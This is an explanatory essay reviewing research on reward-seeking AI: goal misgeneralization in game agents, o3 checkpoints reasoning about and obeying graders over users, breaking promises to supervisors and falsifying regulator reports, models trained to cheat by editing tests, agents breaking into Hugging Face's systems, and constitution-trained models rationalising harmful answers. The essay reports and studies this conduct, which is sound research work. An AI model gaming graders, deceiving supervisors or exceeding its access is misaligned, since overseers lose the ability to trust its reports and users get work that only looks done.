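In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless to them. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of the keys it had already collected. This fits Turner's account well, since collecting keys had regularly come before reward in training.

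Developers can reduce these failures by varying the training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour when the coin was moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. If the coin is sometimes away from the end, an agent that only runs right gets less reward than one that goes to the coin, so training can correct it.

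### Models that know what a grader is

More varied training tasks may not help if a language model is aiming at the grader's approval. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model has read about tests, reward models and how developers train systems like it. It then practises many kinds of task with different graders, and working out what the grader rewards is useful in all of them. Turner noted that a broad range of tasks might strengthen this reasoning about reward, though it would also strengthen the rewarded activities. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model that correctly predicts its grader gets high scores throughout, so new tasks give training nothing to correct.

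Some models reason about their graders in writing. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of these checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that a grader would reward an even one. The model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

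Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from Anthropic. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of grading, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the representation of graders inside Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This last finding is the most informative because it suggests that the model used the representation to earn some of its reward.

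In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

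### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable measure of reward-seeking, because the model can act on beliefs about its grader without stating them, and what it writes may not determine what it does. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and measure how much a model's behaviour changes when they change its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

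They take two copies of a model and train each on about 9,200 synthetic documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader prefers a certain feature f in code, such as double quotation marks, and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If R is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature, the measure is

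gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − R(leadership wants f, grader wants the opposite)

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the leadership, and near zero for one that ignores both. The documents describe only what each authority wants, not how models behave, so the copies can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

Simpler designs failed. When the documents described only one authority, models assumed that the others shared its preference, so a change in behaviour didn't show which authority they were trying to please. When the researchers stated the preferences in the prompt, models sometimes recognised that they were being tested. One model said it should side with users because graders would reward that.

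Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It mostly identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned towards the grader, so the training may just have been too weak to reverse this. Even so, the result is a reason to rely more on changes in the gap than on its absolute size.

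The most striking result concerns honesty. A model needs a certain editing tool to finish a programming task, but to get the access rights it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. After the document training, two o3 checkpoints broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
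|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finished tasks didn't make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. An evaluator who tested only the copy with that belief would have seen it keep its word nearly every time. The same pattern appeared in another test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

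They also measured three neutral features of coding style in 14 kinds of task, at four points in the o3 run. On average, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during training, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law. Their preferences among the other authorities changed much less. The rise varied a lot between kinds of task. It was clear in short Python tasks, but in tasks that included an ethical dilemma, there was only a 17% probability that the preference for the grader over users had risen at all.

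Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two open models to cheat on coding tasks by modifying the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared these with the originals on short Python tasks in which the models could build a list in either of two ways. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned cheating, so learning to cheat seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

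Finetuning a model on false documents may change more than its beliefs. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had learned to edit test files, but after the document training it did so no more often than the original (2% of the time for both). It still found ways to pass an impossible test more often than the original did, at 39% compared with 16%.

Comparisons between checkpoints avoid some of this difficulty, because every checkpoint received the same documents. But later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, which alone could have widened the gap. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. However, they had few such answers from the earliest checkpoint, and none for several kinds of task.

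The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short and simple tasks. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often the released o3 would break a promise.

The gap also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model may seek approval for its own sake, which Højmark and colleagues call terminal reward-seeking. Or it may seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, which they call instrumental reward-seeking. Both motives lead to the same behaviour while a grader is present. An evaluator could try to tell them apart by convincing the model that its scores no longer affect its training or anything else it might care about. A terminal reward-seeker should still do what the grader would score highly, while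 an instrumental one would have no reason to.

### Reward-seeking as a disposition

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model can do on some ranges of inputs and not others. In ordinary chat, a model might rely on its idea of what satisfies users, but it might reason about graders when a task resembles those in its reinforcement learning. The researchers chose coding because developers train models heavily on it and because coding tasks often contain clear signs of how they will be graded. They make no claim about other kinds of task.

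Reward-seeking is then a disposition too. The size of the gap measures its strength, and the range of tasks where the gap appears measures its robustness. An evaluator could list it in a profile beside flattery and caution, along with the test conditions.

It would be an unusual entry, though, because people could use it to predict some of the others. If a model strongly follows the grader in a certain kind of task, anyone who knows what it believes the grader rewards can predict whether it will keep promises, flatter or cut corners there. "It maximises its expected score" may describe the model briefly and accurately in those tasks but be useless in others. A shard theorist could describe the same model as having a drive to satisfy graders, which becomes active when the model sees signs of a test.

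### Training a character first

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model with a well-established character would resist a reward for bad behaviour. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a written statement of the model's principles, which included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking these rules.

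In one experiment, models were rewarded for answering harmful requests written as maths problems and penalised for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 steps of training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in the maths form, compared with 60% for the versions with a constitution. By 120 steps the rates were about the same. The delay was about as long for a version whose constitution had no rule against harm as for the others, so the rule itself doesn't explain it.

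The constitution still influenced how the models explained themselves after it had largely stopped preventing harmful answers. Before giving a harmful answer, the versions with a constitution argued 92% of the time that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model did this 34% of the time. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

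In the other experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. On a set of impossible programming tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the versions with a constitution learned to cheat too. Adding rewards for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. But these versions still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on short written tasks with a scoring rule they could exploit, such as a thank-you note that earns points for words like "grateful".

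Rewarding one kind of behaviour therefore left some earlier tendencies intact on unfamiliar kinds of task, as we would expect from shard theory. This is fairly weak evidence for the theory, because gpt-oss-20b is a small model and longer training might have changed its behaviour more widely. The maths experiment adds little support, since the researchers trained the models to keep refusing plain requests.

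Khursheed and colleagues did not test how the cheating depended on beliefs about graders. A model that learns to cheat on code but not on thank-you notes may be following the grader's preferences only on tasks that resemble its training, or it may have learned a few tricks that work only on code. Researchers could tell which by giving two copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader prefers. If the model follows the grader only in coding, the gap between the copies' behaviour should be large on coding tasks and small on written tasks. If it has learned only tricks, the gap should be small on both.
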